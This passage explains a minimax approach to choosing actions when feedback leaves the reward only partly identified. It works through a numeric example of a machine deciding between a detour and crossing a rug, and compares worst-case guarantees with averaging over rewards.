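Once the questions run out, the machine usually still has a set of possible rewards. Most methods pick one of them and treat it as the truth. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proposes choosing the action whose worst result over the whole set is least bad. If 𝓡 is the set of rewards that fit and L(r, x) is the loss from choosing x when the true reward is r, the best guarantee available is

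$$I = \min_{x}\, \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}}\, L(r, x)$$

They call I the "uninformativeness" of the feedback for the task. Skalse and colleagues' framework determines only whether the data are sufficient, while I measures how much can go wrong when they aren't. If I is too large, the machine should ask for more feedback, or its designer must accept a weaker guarantee.

Suppose someone moves the furniture so that the detour takes ten moves. A machine that has seen only the original demonstration, and assumes a penalty of at most 10, can infer only that the penalty lies between 0.81 and 10. The detour could lose up to 1.83 and the straight walk up to 12.3, so the machine takes the detour. The two comparisons with the strolls narrow the range to between 1.47 and 2.43. The detour could now lose up to 0.82 and the straight walk up to 0.66, so the machine crosses the rug. The comparisons have changed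 the decision and cut the worst-case loss by almost two-thirds. Choosing between the walks at random, with suitable probabilities, would lower the expected loss further, to at most 0.37.

The person's actual penalty is 2, so the two walks are worth 3.49 and 3.48. Either choice would have been fine, and the worst-case figure greatly overstates the danger. The same two researchers recommended averaging in their other 2025 paper, but here they use the worst case because they assume no probabilities over the rewards. A designer who has good reason to think some rewards are more likely than others can use the average, but its guarantee then depends on those probabilities being right.
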